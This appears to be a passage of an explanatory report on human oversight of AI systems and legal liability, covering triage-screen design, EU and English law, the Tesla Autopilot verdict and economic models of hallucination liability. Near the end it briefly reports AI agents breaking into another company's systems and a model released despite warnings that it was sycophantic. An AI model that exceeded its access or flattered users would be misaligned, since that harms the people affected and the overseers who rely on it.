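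Two of the measures are new and untested. One would track whether overseers ask for more information when the stakes rise. The other would check whether the agent's output becomes more confident or easier to skim as its overseer tires, which could happen if developers train agents on the approvals of tired people. Mitchell and colleagues warn that all such monitoring is workplace surveillance, which employers could use to evaluate staff. Monitoring can also become unreliable when staff know about it. For example, a nurse who knows that the hospital times each review can leave the screen open without reading it.

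### Redesigning the triage screen

The current triage screen shows level 4, two reasons and a button to confirm. A better one could work like this:

1. The nurse enters the symptoms and chooses a level before the program shows its own.
2. If the two levels match, the level takes effect without another click.
3. If they differ, the screen shows both, the expected wait at each, and any important test that is missing, such as a recording of the heart's electrical activity (an ECG).
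4. The more urgent level stands until a second nurse has looked at the patient.
5. Anyone can later move the patient up with one click.

The fourth step gives the first nurse a useful option besides choosing a level. Gaube and colleagues count flagging a case, escalating a decision, and correcting an output as interventions. The step also makes delay safer, because a patient whose case is disputed waits at the higher level.

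A hypothetical example illustrates the new screen's benefit and the work it adds. Suppose the program rates 200 of 10,000 patients as less urgent than they are, and nurses using the current screen correct 30 of these errors. With the new screen, suppose nurses independently choose a more urgent level than the program does for 100 of those 200 patients and for 800 of the other 9,800. A second nurse then reviews these 900 patients. If the second nurse is right about four in five patients in each group, the department corrects 80 of the program's errors, 50 more than with the current screen, but leaves 160 patients at a needlessly urgent level. At two minutes per review and ten extra seconds per patient for choosing a level first, the added work is about 58 hours, or about 70 minutes for each additional error corrected.

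Deciding first might still not help the woman with the aching jaw. If the nurse also chooses level 4, there is no disagreement and the screen shows no warning. This approach helps only with errors that the person would avoid alone, and few nurses may suspect a heart attack without chest pain. To protect patients like her, the hospital needs a fixed rule that nobody over 50 with jaw pain and nausea gets a low-urgency level before an ECG. The program can apply that rule every time, without relying on the nurse's attention or sense of responsibility.

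## Who is liable in law when an AI system causes harm?

If the woman with the aching jaw suffers lasting damage to her heart, she may be able to claim compensation from the hospital, the developer or both. What she has to prove depends on the country and on when the program went on sale. A regulator may also fine a company for breaking safety rules, but she receives none of that money.

### Oversight duties under the AI Act

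Article 14 of the AI Act requires the developer of a high-risk system to design it so that people can oversee it effectively while it is in use. The developer must enable them to understand the system's limits, notice malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system.

Article 26 requires the deployer, here the hospital, to follow the developer's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also monitor the program, tell the developer about risks and keep the automatic logs for at least six months.

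A hospital that trains its nurses and then leaves them no time to think has arguably failed to support them. But neither article sets a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch. Nurses might still confirm nearly every wrong level even if the developer added a warning about automation bias, an explanation and an override button. Because Article 14 calls for effective oversight, a regulator could ask for evidence that the design works, such as a test with planted errors.

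These duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them in July because technical standards and national authorities were not ready. For the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, such as hiring and credit scoring, they now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026. For AI built into products that already have their own EU safety rules, including medical devices (National Law Review), they start on 2 August 2028. Annex III includes emergency triage systems, but a triage program may also be a medical device, in which case the earlier date presumably applies. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) notes that the delay does not change the duties themselves.

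If a private hospital installs a triage program before the starting date, for example, Articles 14 and 26 will not apply to it unless its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

The regulation also weakened the general duty to train staff in AI. Companies must support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level of it. Article 26 still requires trained overseers for high-risk systems. Another change could help overseers indirectly, because when a company turns somebody else's AI system into a high-risk one, the original developer must now tell that company about known limitations and ways the system fails. The original developer can avoid this duty by clearly specifying that nobody may put the system to high-risk use.

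### The new product liability directive

The AI Act gives injured people no right to damages, but they can seek them under the European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024), which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026. The directive covers products that companies put on the market or into service after 8 December 2026. Older products remain under a 1985 directive, which left unclear what counted as a "product", according to EU Monitor's *Considerations on COM(2022)495*.

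The new directive makes clear that software is a product, except for free and open-source software supplied outside a business. Liability is strict, so the patient must prove that the program was defective, that she suffered damage and that the defect caused it, but not that the developer was careless.

A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must consider all the circumstances, including foreseeable use and any ability to keep learning after the sale. If the whole purpose of a product is to prevent damage, they must also consider any failure to do so. A product is not defective merely because a better version exists. A program can be as safe as people are entitled to expect and still make errors with some patients, so strict liability for defects does not cover every error.

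The developer can also escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time. A developer that could have found the defect but did not look cannot use this defence. For software that the developer continues to control, the relevant time includes the period after the sale. The defence leaves the victim to bear some of the harms that Matthias worried about. Member states may keep existing rules that remove it, and may introduce new ones for particular kinds of product.

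Several companies may owe compensation for the same injury. They include the maker of a defective component, such as a language model inside a triage product, and the importer if the manufacturer is outside the EU. A hospital also counts as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the program without the developer's consent and then puts it into service. The developer cannot use a contract to limit what it owes the patient. It also cannot pay her less because the nurse confirmed the wrong level, since under the directive only the patient's own fault, or that of someone she is responsible for, can reduce a manufacturer's liability.

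### Proving a defect

A patient cannot inspect the model. Once she has presented enough evidence to make her claim plausible, the court must order the developer to disclose relevant evidence that it holds, within the limits of what is necessary and proportionate. The court can protect trade secrets while doing so. It must presume that the product was defective if:

- the developer fails to disclose that evidence;
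- the patient shows that the product broke mandatory safety rules meant to prevent this kind of damage; or
- an obvious malfunction in normal use caused the damage.

If the product is defective and the damage is typical of such a defect, the court must presume that the defect caused the damage. A further presumption applies when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect or a causal link is likely. Htin's *Redefining the Standard of Human Oversight for AI Negligence* leaves out the second condition. The developer may rebut any of these presumptions.

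The delay to the AI Act makes the second presumption on the list less useful for now. A patient cannot show that a program broke Article 14 until the article applies to it, although she may be able to rely on the rules on medical devices instead.

### Losses that the directive leaves out

The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of data, but not property or data used only for work. It also covers financial losses that result from this harm, such as an injured patient's lost wages. It does not cover purely financial losses, so people have no claim under it if a program wrongly refuses them a loan. If a program in Europe wrongly accused people of fraud, as Michigan's MIDAS program did, they would have no claim under it either. Companies cannot claim for their own losses.

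The AI Liability Directive, which the European Commission proposed in 2022 and dropped in 2025, would have filled part of this gap. Claimants would still have had to prove fault, but courts could have ordered disclosure about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presumed that a company's fault had caused the AI system's output. The directive would also have covered losses outside product liability, such as a job applicant's losses from discrimination by an AI system.

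On 22 October 2026 the European Parliament debated whether to bring such rules back. *Von der Leyen's centrist allies clash over AI liability rules* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the Socialist Alex Agius Saliba called the withdrawal "a big mistake". The Green member Kim van Sparrentak compared AI to an exploding phone charger, for which the manufacturer has to pay, and asked for a liability act that also covers development and testing. Arba Kokalari, of the centre-right, replied that the EU already has a full rulebook in the AI Act. Henna Virkkunen, who is in charge of technology policy at the Commission, had said a week earlier that the Act was enough to deal with autonomous agents. But the dispute does not follow party lines exactly. Interviewed in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?* (Jahangir, 2026), the policy researcher Risto Uuk counted the centre-right member Axel Voss among those who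 see gaps in the law.

The new directive already treats software that injures someone much like a charger, which weakens Van Sparrentak's comparison. The case for a further law is stronger for harms like the one Stanciuc mentions, in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in summer 2026. Hugging Face could not use the directive because it is a company. A developer also has a defence if it had neither sold the system nor put it into service, which may exclude some accidents during testing. Victims of such accidents can still sue under national law, but they usually have to prove fault without the help the withdrawn directive would have given them. The AI Act, on which Kokalari relies, does not solve this problem because it provides for fines and corrective orders rather than compensation.

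### English law

England has no general statute on AI liability. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, a group of legal experts chaired by the judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published a statement on how existing English law applies to unintended harm from AI. The statement does not bind the courts, but Legal IT Insider's *AI liability clarified?* notes that judges have adopted the group's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts.

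The taskforce starts from the position that an AI system is not a legal person and so cannot be liable for anything. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) explains that nobody can therefore be vicariously liable for an AI system, because vicarious liability is liability for another person's wrong. A hospital can be vicariously liable for a nurse who uses an AI system carelessly, but not if the nurse was careful and the system was faulty.

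The patient may also benefit from the "non-delegable" duties that some organisations, including hospitals, owe. These organisations remain responsible for protecting people even if they give the work to someone else. In the taskforce's example, an NHS Trust, a public body that runs hospitals, buys a diagnostic tool from a developer. According to Shoosmiths' *New tech old law part 2*, the Trust cannot avoid liability to a patient by blaming the developer for a defect. A&O Shearman's *AI liability no regulation no caselaw no problem for English law* adds that this could hold even if the Trust took all reasonable steps to keep patients safe. The Trust could then ask the developer to contribute to the damages.

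Outside such duties, most claims depend on a contract or on negligence. SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026) reports the taskforce's view that careless users are likely to be liable for foreseeable harm. The taskforce also considers that developers of tools for a narrow task may often owe a duty of care to the people affected, while developers of general-purpose models are less exposed to liability when somebody else uses a model in an unforeseeable or poorly tested way. The developer of a triage program would therefore be easier to sue than the company whose language model it runs on. Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* adds that developers face a greater risk of liability as their systems need less human input.

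Professionals may be liable for negligence if they use an unsuitable AI tool or fail to check its output, but also if they don't use AI where a competent colleague would have. Once most hospitals rely on triage software, for example, a hospital could be sued for not using it.

The taskforce also discusses harm with several causes. Suppose three careless parties each add an hour to a patient's wait, and a two-hour delay is enough to damage the heart. Each party could truthfully say that the damage would have happened without its delay. In such cases, English courts can ask whether each party "materially contributed" to the damage, and the taskforce sees no reason in principle why they could not do the same when AI is involved.

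A victim's own carelessness can reduce the damages. In the taskforce's example, a driver takes a route that an AI system proposed, despite knowing that it is hazardous and that a safer one exists. The triage patient made no such choice, so their damages would not be reduced.

Strict liability is narrower in England than in the EU. SCL reports that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 typically covers AI only when it is part of a tangible product, so most standalone software is excluded, though the Law Commission is reviewing these rules. If a developer starts selling a standalone triage program next year, a patient harmed by it in Dublin could claim against the developer without proving carelessness, once Ireland has applied the directive. A patient in Manchester probably could not, but might not need to claim against the developer if the hospital owed a non-delegable duty.

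### Companies that blamed the chatbot or the user

Air Canada's chatbot told a customer, Jake Moffatt, that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight. The airline's policy did not allow this, and it refused to pay. The airline argued before a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia that the chatbot was a "separate legal entity that is responsible for its own actions" (Schneier, 2026, *AI and Liability*). If that argument had succeeded, Moffatt could not have recovered anything, because nobody can collect damages from a chatbot.

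In 2024 the tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, and ordered it to pay about 812 Canadian dollars. Moffatt's loss was purely financial, so a product liability rule like the EU's would not have covered it. The decision does not bind other courts, but it shows how ordinary negligence law can apply to a chatbot's wrong answer.

In June 2026 a court in Munich held Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. Google argued that users can check the answers and know not to trust AI blindly. The court rejected this argument and called the summaries "above all an expression of Google's business activities". If the ruling stands, Google cannot treat its own summaries like links to other people's pages. An English court might instead ask whether the company had participated in or authorised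 the publication.

In the Canadian case, too, the airline argued that the customer could have found the right information elsewhere on its website. The tribunal saw no reason for a customer to have to check one part of the site against another. That is consistent with reducing damages for a driver who follows a route they know is hazardous, because the driver knows about the danger, while the customer only had a way to check the answer. It would also be odd to require more checking from a customer than from trained overseers, who often miss errors.

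### Benavides v. Tesla

The most valuable of these cases concerns a driver who was supposed to supervise an automated system. On 25 April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using its Autopilot driver-assistance feature. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, according to Claims Journal (2026). The car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked SUV. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, who was standing next to the SUV, and injured Dillon Angulo.

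In August 2025 a federal jury found McGee 67% responsible and Tesla 33% (Marquette Law School, 2025). It set compensation at $129 million, of which Tesla's share was about $42.6 million, and ordered Tesla to pay another $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish and deter. Tesla's total came to about $243 million. Judge Beth Bloom refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to Hoodline's *Miami judge tells Tesla to pay up in 243 million Autopilot crash* (2026).

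The plaintiffs argued that the car lacked three safeguards: a limit on where drivers could use Autopilot, a camera to check that the driver was watching the road, and automatic braking for hazards outside the lane. The first two concern oversight, because they would have restricted Autopilot to roads it could handle and kept the driver attentive.

Tesla appealed, and in July 2026 the U.S. Chamber of Commerce and three other business groups filed a brief supporting the company. *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that McGee overrode the car's safety features by pressing the accelerator, that no 2019 car would have prevented the crash, and that braking for hazards outside the lane could make a car stop for dangers that do not exist. It also argues that such verdicts discourage companies from adding safety features at all, because Tesla was held liable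 for leaving out further safeguards after providing one.

The argument about what was available in 2019 is only partly convincing, because Cadillac's Super Cruise, introduced in 2017, already worked only on mapped highways and used a camera to watch the driver. Florida law allows a jury to consider whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk, and Super Cruise is some evidence that two of the three safeguards were feasible. It is harder to say whether they would have changed what McGee did. With Autopilot unavailable on that road, he might have watched where he was going, or he might have reached for the phone anyway.

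The punitive damages may be easier to challenge than the finding of fault. They are nearly five times Tesla's share of the compensation, though only about one and a half times the total compensation. The business groups contend that an award this large violates both Florida law and the US Constitution. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026), a page that tracks the appeal, lists it as pending, with its latest update from July 2026.

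By assigning part of the fault to McGee, the driver overseeing the system, the jury reduced the compensation Tesla owed by about $86 million. Under the EU's new directive, the manufacturer of a defective car would owe the injured people full compensation, because McGee would be a third party and his mistake would not reduce the amount. The manufacturer could then try to recover some of the money from him under national law, but it would bear the loss if he could not pay.

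### American statutes

Claims like this one mostly rest on state tort law, but some states have passed statutes about AI. California's AB 316, which took effect in January 2026, bars defendants who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing that the system caused the harm autonomously. This rules out the kind of argument Air Canada tried. Defendants can still deny that they caused the harm, argue that nobody could have foreseen it, or point to other people's fault. Utah has a similar but narrower rule for violations of its consumer protection laws.

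Texas's Responsible AI Governance Act, also in effect since January 2026, gives a defence to companies that follow a recognised risk-management framework, such as the one from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the act, so the defence would not block an injured patient's negligence claim, although Htin calls it a safe harbour from liability. Electrek reports that a Florida bill to limit the liability of companies that make driving systems died in committee in March 2026.

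### Can an overseer be negligent if control was impossible?

Unlike McGee, who could have watched the road, the triage nurse may have had no realistic way of catching the error. A person is not negligent for failing to do something impossible, but it is hard to decide what was possible, especially when everybody in court already knows that the patient was having a heart attack.

Htin uses a formula from the American judge Learned Hand. Failing to take a precaution is negligent if

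*B* < *P* × *L*

where *B* is the burden of the precaution, *P* the probability of the harm it would prevent, and *L* the size of the loss. The answer depends on whose precaution the court is considering.

Suppose the nurse sees 50 patients in an eight-hour shift, and the program rates one of them as less urgent than they are. An independent check takes four extra minutes per patient, or more than three hours per shift. The nurse would have to leave other patients waiting, perhaps including another with a heart attack, so the burden is very high. The hospital could instead pay €400 per shift for a second nurse, who would catch half of these errors. If one uncaught error in 50 leads to a loss of €200,000, the second nurse prevents an expected loss of 1 × 0.5 × 0.02 × €200,000, or €2,000, per shift. On these invented figures, the hospital was negligent for not hiring the second nurse, but the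 nurse was not negligent for skipping the check.

In an article on Spanish and French law, Marnie Morella Silva Urdaneta sets out four conditions for effective control (abstract in Legal Theory Blog's *Silva Urdaneta on Effective Human Oversight and Fault-Based Civil Liability*, 2026). The overseer needs relevant information, an understanding of how the system works, a real chance to contradict it and the power to intervene. An overseer's signature does not prove that any of these conditions was met. Of the four, the triage nurse clearly had only the power to intervene.

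Silva Urdaneta adds that the nurse's lack of control does not automatically make the hospital or the developer liable. A court must still find out who controlled the conditions that mattered, and whether better oversight would have prevented the harm. The hospital, for example, controlled staffing but could not retrain the model.

Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act impose their duties on developers and deployers, not on individual nurses. The Act therefore does not fit Htin's argument that a law demanding impossible vigilance makes every overseer break it just by doing the job. As Silva Urdaneta suggests, a court may still treat the two articles as evidence of what a careful company would have done. The nurse is in more danger from a judge or jury who underestimates how hard the error was to notice.

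Overseers do not escape liability just because the job was hard. A nurse who had time to look at a patient and chose not to would probably be negligent. A nurse who knew for months that proper checks were impossible and never told the hospital might also be negligent, although a court would have to consider whether speaking up would have changed anything.

Htin would make deployers liable for putting a person in the loop without designing the job around human limits or training that person to handle the system's failures. A developer would be presumed negligent after an unexplained harm unless it could show it had followed a recognised standard. The first proposal puts the duty on the deployer, which decides how many patients the nurse sees. The second is weaker, because a developer can follow a risk-management standard without measuring how many errors overseers catch.

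### Why the party with the duty may lack the records

Proving any of this requires records. Piernot observes in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?* that the organisation that has to explain a decision often does not hold the evidence. Its own logs may show an AI service's inputs and outputs, but not the model version, its instructions, the thresholds or the later processing. The software supplier, the developer of the underlying model or a cloud provider may hold that information. If one of them has since updated the system, rerunning the case may give a different answer.

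In the triage case, the hospital's records show the symptoms, level 4 and the nurse's click. They may not show how close the program came to assigning level 3, or whether the developer had changed the threshold the week before. The hospital might therefore be unable to defend itself or to prove that the developer should share the cost.

The directive's disclosure rule covers only evidence that a defendant has, so it does not help if nobody kept the log. Under the AI Act, a deployer may be able to delete logs after six months, whereas an injured person has three years to sue after learning of the damage, the defect and who is liable. Laws on medical records may require longer storage, but not necessarily of the technical details. A hospital could protect itself with a contract that requires the developer to store the model version and threshold with every recommendation for as long as a patient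 can sue.

### Who pays for the missed heart attack?

Suppose the program is standalone software that went on sale after 8 December 2026. Suppose also that the developer knew it did badly on heart attacks without chest pain but told the hospital only its overall accuracy. The likely positions are as follows.

| Party | In an EU country | In England |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Pays if the program was defective, even if the developer was careful and the nurse was not | Pays the patient if it was careless, and may have to contribute to what the hospital pays |
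| Hospital | Depends on national law, usually on fault such as poor staffing | May have to pay for a defect in the program even if it was careful, and for a careless nurse |
| Nurse | Not negligent if a reasonable nurse would have missed the error too | The same |

The main dispute in an EU country would be whether the program was defective. The developer could argue that no triage method catches every heart attack, and that its program makes fewer mistakes than nurses do alone. The patient could reply that good performance on people with chest pain did not help her. Hospitals use triage to prevent harm from delay, and the developer could have foreseen both her kind of case and a busy department. The developer's silence about the weakness would help her most, because courts must consider how a company presents its product, and a warning would have taken almost no effort or expense. If the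 developer had warned the hospital clearly, the program might not be defective, and the hospital's failure to act on the warning would matter more.

The patient must also show that the delay harmed her. Suppose immediate treatment would have given her a 40% chance of avoiding lasting damage, and the three-hour wait reduced it to 10%. She would probably have suffered the damage even with immediate treatment. An English court would therefore reject a claim based only on her lost chance, although she might still succeed by showing that the delay materially contributed to the damage. A French court can compensate her for the lost chance itself. If her full loss is €500,000, the 30 percentage points she lost would be worth €150,000.

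The patient may be paid long before the hospital and the developer settle who bears the cost. If an English hospital pays her, it can seek a contribution from the developer. But if their contract caps the developer's liability at, say, a year's licence fee, the hospital could pay most of the damages for a weakness it did not know about and could not fix.

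## How does liability change what companies build and deploy?

If a contract makes a hospital pay for harm caused by a weakness that only the developer could fix, the developer has little reason to fix it. Economists judge liability rules mainly by such effects on future conduct. In the standard analysis, which Darapaneni and colleagues take from Steven Shavell's work on accident law, liability should fall on whoever can reduce expected harm at the lowest cost. If several parties could each reduce the harm, any party exempt from liability will do too little to prevent it. Darapaneni and colleagues complain that the person who approves an AI agent's last step can be held liable, while the designer of the component that caused the error cannot.

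### Care, scale and the ability to pay

Suppose a triage program has a 10% chance each year of a fault that injures many patients and causes €10 million in harm. The developer could lower the chance to 4% by spending €300,000 a year on testing. Expected harm would fall from €1 million to €400,000 a year, so the testing is worth its cost. The program earns €600,000 a year before paying for testing and damages. The table shows the developer's expected profit if it can pay any damages and courts always notice missing tests.

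| Rule | Without testing | With testing | Developer's best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No liability | €600,000 | €300,000 | Sell without testing |
| Negligence | −€400,000 | €300,000 | Test and sell |
| Strict liability | −€400,000 | −€100,000 | Do not sell |

Under both liability rules, the developer does better by testing than by not testing. But under negligence, once it has tested, it has no reason to limit how widely it sells the program. Strict liability also makes it pay for harm from the faults that remain, so in this example it withdraws the program. Withdrawal is the right outcome if the €600,000 reflects everything the program is worth, because testing and the remaining harm cost €700,000. But if patients gain another €500,000 from shorter waits, and the developer cannot charge for that benefit, its withdrawal costs society €400,000 a year.

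A developer with only €2 million to lose, by contrast, sells without testing under either rule. Testing would cost it €300,000 but reduce its expected damages by only €120,000, from €200,000 to €80,000. Strict liability would drive the well-funded developer out of this market and leave the poorer, less careful one in it.

The two rules differ less in American practice than in the table. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) describes how "strict" product liability has drifted back towards negligence. A plaintiff who claims a design was defective has to show that a reasonable alternative existed. Truly strict liability still applies to manufacturing defects, and the paper considers it a viable option for AI.

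Damages affect products only if the people who run the company respond to them. *AI Accountability from the Outside In* (Petrin, 2026) explains that harm to outsiders can also lead to claims against directors and officers, including claims that shareholders bring on the company's behalf. Courts have given almost no specific guidance on what directors must do about AI. Petrin expects rulings on companies' liability to help fill that gap, so a verdict against one developer could change what other companies' boards ask about testing.

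### A model of hallucinations

In the example, only the developer could prevent the harm. Often the user can also prevent it, by checking the output. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, model this situation for hallucinations, which are plausible but false outputs. The model has two players, a developer and an expert such as a doctor or lawyer, who act in this order:

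1. The developer decides how much to invest in accuracy and sets a price. Buyers know how good the technology is in general but cannot see this investment.
2. The expert decides whether to buy the system.
3. The system advises for or against a risky action, such as surgery. If it is reliable in this case, the advice is correct. If it hallucinates, the advice is no better than a coin toss.
4. The expert decides whether to pay the cost of a check, which exposes some hallucinations but not all.
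5. The expert takes either the risky action or a safe one. The risky action benefits the expert, but if it goes wrong it harms a patient or client and damages the expert's reputation.

An expert who is liable bears every consequence of the decision, and so checks exactly when checking is worthwhile. But the developer then invests nothing in accuracy, because it pays no damages and cannot charge more for accuracy that buyers cannot see. If the developer is liable instead, it does invest, but the expert usually checks too little because they no longer pay for the harm.

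Suppose the risky action is too dangerous to take without favourable advice. A liable expert who would otherwise follow such advice checks it if

*m* × *h* × [*q*(*H* + *d*) − *V*] > *k*

where *h* is the chance that the advice is a hallucination, *m* the chance that a check exposes it, and *k* the cost of the check. The term in square brackets is the expected loss from acting without useful advice. It depends on the chance that the action goes wrong (*q*), the harm to the patient (*H*), the damage to the expert's reputation (*d*) and the benefit of acting (*V*).

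De Chiara and colleagues illustrate the model with *V* = 4, *d* = 4, *H* = 20, *q* = 0.3, *m* = 0.8 and *k* = 0.2, which makes the term in brackets 3.2. If the system is reliable half the time, about 42% of its favourable advice is hallucinated, and a check is worth about 1.07, or about five times its cost. If it is reliable 90% of the time, about 7% of its favourable advice is hallucinated, and a check is worth 0.19, slightly less than its cost.

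The next table shows the outcomes calculated for three starting levels of reliability, using the same values and the paper's formula for the cost of investment. Combined profit is also the paper's measure of social welfare, because it subtracts full compensation for the victims.

| Reliability at the start | Who is liable | Does the expert check? | Reliability after investment | Cases that end in harm | Combined profit |
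|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Expert | Yes | 50% | 1.5% | 1.12 |
| 50% | Developer | No | 63% | 5.5% | 0.99 |
| 80% | Expert | Yes | 80% | 0.6% | 2.04 |
| 80% | Developer | No | 89% | 1.6% | 2.19 |
| 90% | Expert | No | 90% | 1.5% | 2.36 |
| 90% | Developer | No | 98% | 0.3% | 2.60 |

At 50%, the expert's checks are worth more than the developer's investment, so it is better to hold the expert liable. At 90%, the expert does not check under either rule, so holding the expert liable achieves nothing, while holding the developer liable improves the system. Holding the user liable therefore helps only if it leads them to monitor the system, and the best rule can change as the technology improves.

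At 80%, developer liability gives the higher combined profit even though more patients are harmed, because the expert saves the cost of checking and takes more of the risky actions that turn out well. Someone who values preventing injuries over combined profit would therefore keep the expert liable for longer. Harm also rises when the expert is liable, from 0.6% to 1.5% of cases as the system improves from 80% to 90%, because the expert stops checking.

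These results assume that a check exposes 80% of hallucinations, in which case a liable expert checks whenever reliability is between about 14% and 89%. The testers in Anthropic's coding study stopped only 14% of dangerous commands. If checks exposed hallucinations at that rate (*m* = 0.14), a liable expert would check only when reliability is between about 36% and 47%, and developer liability would give the higher combined profit throughout that range. Poor human checking is therefore an argument for moving liability from users to developers.

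Better checking by the expert can also lead the developer to invest less in accuracy. If the developer is liable but expects the expert to catch four hallucinations in five, extra accuracy saves it only a fifth as much in damages as it would without checking. When the developer is liable, an expert who cares greatly about reputation may also avoid a useful system because they expect to skip the check and fear the embarrassment of an error.

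De Chiara and colleagues also consider making the developer liable only if the expert checked. This encourages checking, but some of it is wasted because the expert does it only to escape liability. Once the system is good enough that nobody checks, the developer escapes liability and stops investing. Courts would also have to distinguish a real check from nominal oversight. Splitting the damages between the developer and the expert avoids the extremes, but the developer still invests less when the expert's share is larger.

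De Chiara and colleagues' results depend heavily on the assumption that buyers cannot see the developer's investment. If buyers could see how accurate the system was, they would pay more for a better one, and holding only the expert liable would give the best result. Independent tests in the setting where an expert works could therefore give developers some of the same incentive as liability. De Chiara and colleagues do not test their model against data, and they assume that everyone can pay the damages they owe. They cite earlier work by Hay and Spier, who found that making manufacturers cover the damages users cannot afford may be desirable.

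### When checking or fixing adds to liability

Real liability rules can discourage the checks that the model is meant to encourage. In English law, for example, a company is liable for a defamatory statement only if it counts as a publisher, which the UK taskforce's statement on AI harm says means that it participated in or authorised the publication. According to Mishcon de Reya, a company is more likely to meet this test if it manually reviews the AI's output before publication, or if it deliberately deploys AI to publish statements to the public in the course of its business.

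A website might let customers use AI to write and post profiles of local builders. An employee who read each profile first could remove false accusations of fraud. But this would make the company more likely to count as the publisher of any accusation the employee missed, so it might choose not to review the profiles.

The second part of the test limits this incentive. A news site that has AI write its articles cannot escape liability by leaving them unread, because it deployed the AI to publish. Slaughter and May's *New statement on liability for AI harms* calls liability for such "robo-journalism" straightforward, but says the publisher may be harder to identify in other cases. CMS's *UKJT consultation*, on the draft statement, notes that the defences of honest opinion and public interest are also unlikely to be available if no person reviewed the output. The test therefore discourages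 review mainly where a company's role is unclear, as with the website for builders.

Adding a disclaimer costs a company less than reviewing its chatbot's answers. According to A&O Shearman, a company may be less likely to be liable for a false answer if it labels the chatbot's answers as AI-generated and says it does not review them. Shoosmiths advises companies to warn users that a chatbot may be inaccurate. The warning helps people who can check the answer elsewhere, but it does not make the answer more accurate.

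Fixing a product can also add to liability. The taskforce thinks that a developer of an AI application is more likely to owe a duty of care if it has already issued updates to address risks of harm. A&O Shearman sees an obvious risk of perverse incentives, but expects other concerns to outweigh it, because without the update more people may be injured, and the developer will look careless if a court finds that it owed a duty anyway. That argument is convincing for a product the developer still sells, but less so for an old one that brings in no money, which the developer could stop maintaining.

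### Contracts that pass losses on

A developer can also leave its product unchanged and shift the losses to someone else. Steep writes in *Unlimited Liability*, an essay on AI in business, that vendors normally disclaim liability for errors and customers accept the risk by using the product. One exception is Microsoft's promise to cover copyright claims arising from its Copilot assistant, but it does not cover errors in, say, medical guidance. De Chiara and colleagues suggest that such a promise can attract customers and commit the company to invest in preventing infringement. A vendor that made the same promise for medical errors would have a similar reason to prevent them.

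A company that builds its product on another company's model may have to compensate its customers without being able to recover the money from the model's developer, a position A&O Shearman calls the "squeezed middle". It then bears the loss for a model it can test but cannot retrain.

Banks are trying to pass losses from AI agents on to customers. On 13 October 2026, JPMorgan Chase warned that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any losses, according to ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026). *Major Banks Warn Customers Could Be Liable For AI Mistakes* (Michelle, 2026) reported in November that major US banks were giving similar warnings. Customers decide whether to use an agent, so a warning may prevent some losses, but the developer is much better placed to find the agent's faults. The EU's new product liability directive would not help these customers, because it does not cover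 purely financial losses.

Hong (2026) reported in *‘You don’t want rogue agents’* that JPMorgan, citing security risks, is also blocking outside agents from logging in to customers' accounts or acting on them. Like the developer's withdrawal in the first example, blocking prevents harm by reducing use, and it stops reliable agents along with unreliable ones.

### Insurance and its exclusions

Insurance could give the developer with €2 million a reason to test. Suppose the law requires it to buy cover for the other €8 million of possible damages. A fair premium would be €800,000 without testing and €320,000 with it. Testing would then save the developer €480,000 in premiums and €120,000 in its own expected damages. The total of €600,000 is twice the cost of testing. Under strict liability, the developer would still lose money, so it would leave the market as its richer competitor did.

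This works only if the insurer can tell whether the developer has tested. The law would also have to make the insurance compulsory, because a company with little to lose has little reason to pay for insurance that mainly protects patients. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), which studies insurers as regulators of the most advanced AI developers, adds that insurers' influence depends on how far liability extends, and argues that no-fault liability generally complements regulation by insurance. If insurers prove very good at reducing a certain kind of harm, that is also a reason to make developers more liable for it.

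Some insurers have instead started excluding AI from ordinary business policies. An exclusion may make a rich company more careful, because it has to bear the loss itself. But if the company is poor, its victims may get nothing, and no insurer has a reason to inspect its tests. Insurers have reason to be cautious because many businesses rely on the same few models. Steep warns that a bad update could affect them all at once, leading to many simultaneous claims instead of the steady number that insurers can plan for.

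### Incident reports as evidence

When a developer reports what went wrong, other companies can learn from the report, but plaintiffs can also use it against the developer. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, 15 states demanded answers from the company, according to the Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI*. On 14 October, eight states sued OpenAI in separate but coordinated cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the complaints cite OpenAI's own admissions about the incident. Iowa's complaint also includes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

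Internal warnings can become evidence in the same way. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) summarises claims that OpenAI released GPT-4o despite internal warnings that it was dangerously sycophantic, meaning too ready to tell users what they want to hear. A manager who fears such a lawsuit might fix the problem, or might tell staff to stop putting warnings in writing. Petrin points out a related weakness in rules that require proof of knowledge or intent, since AI can cause harm without anyone at the company having either. Such rules could also reward a company for not investigating.

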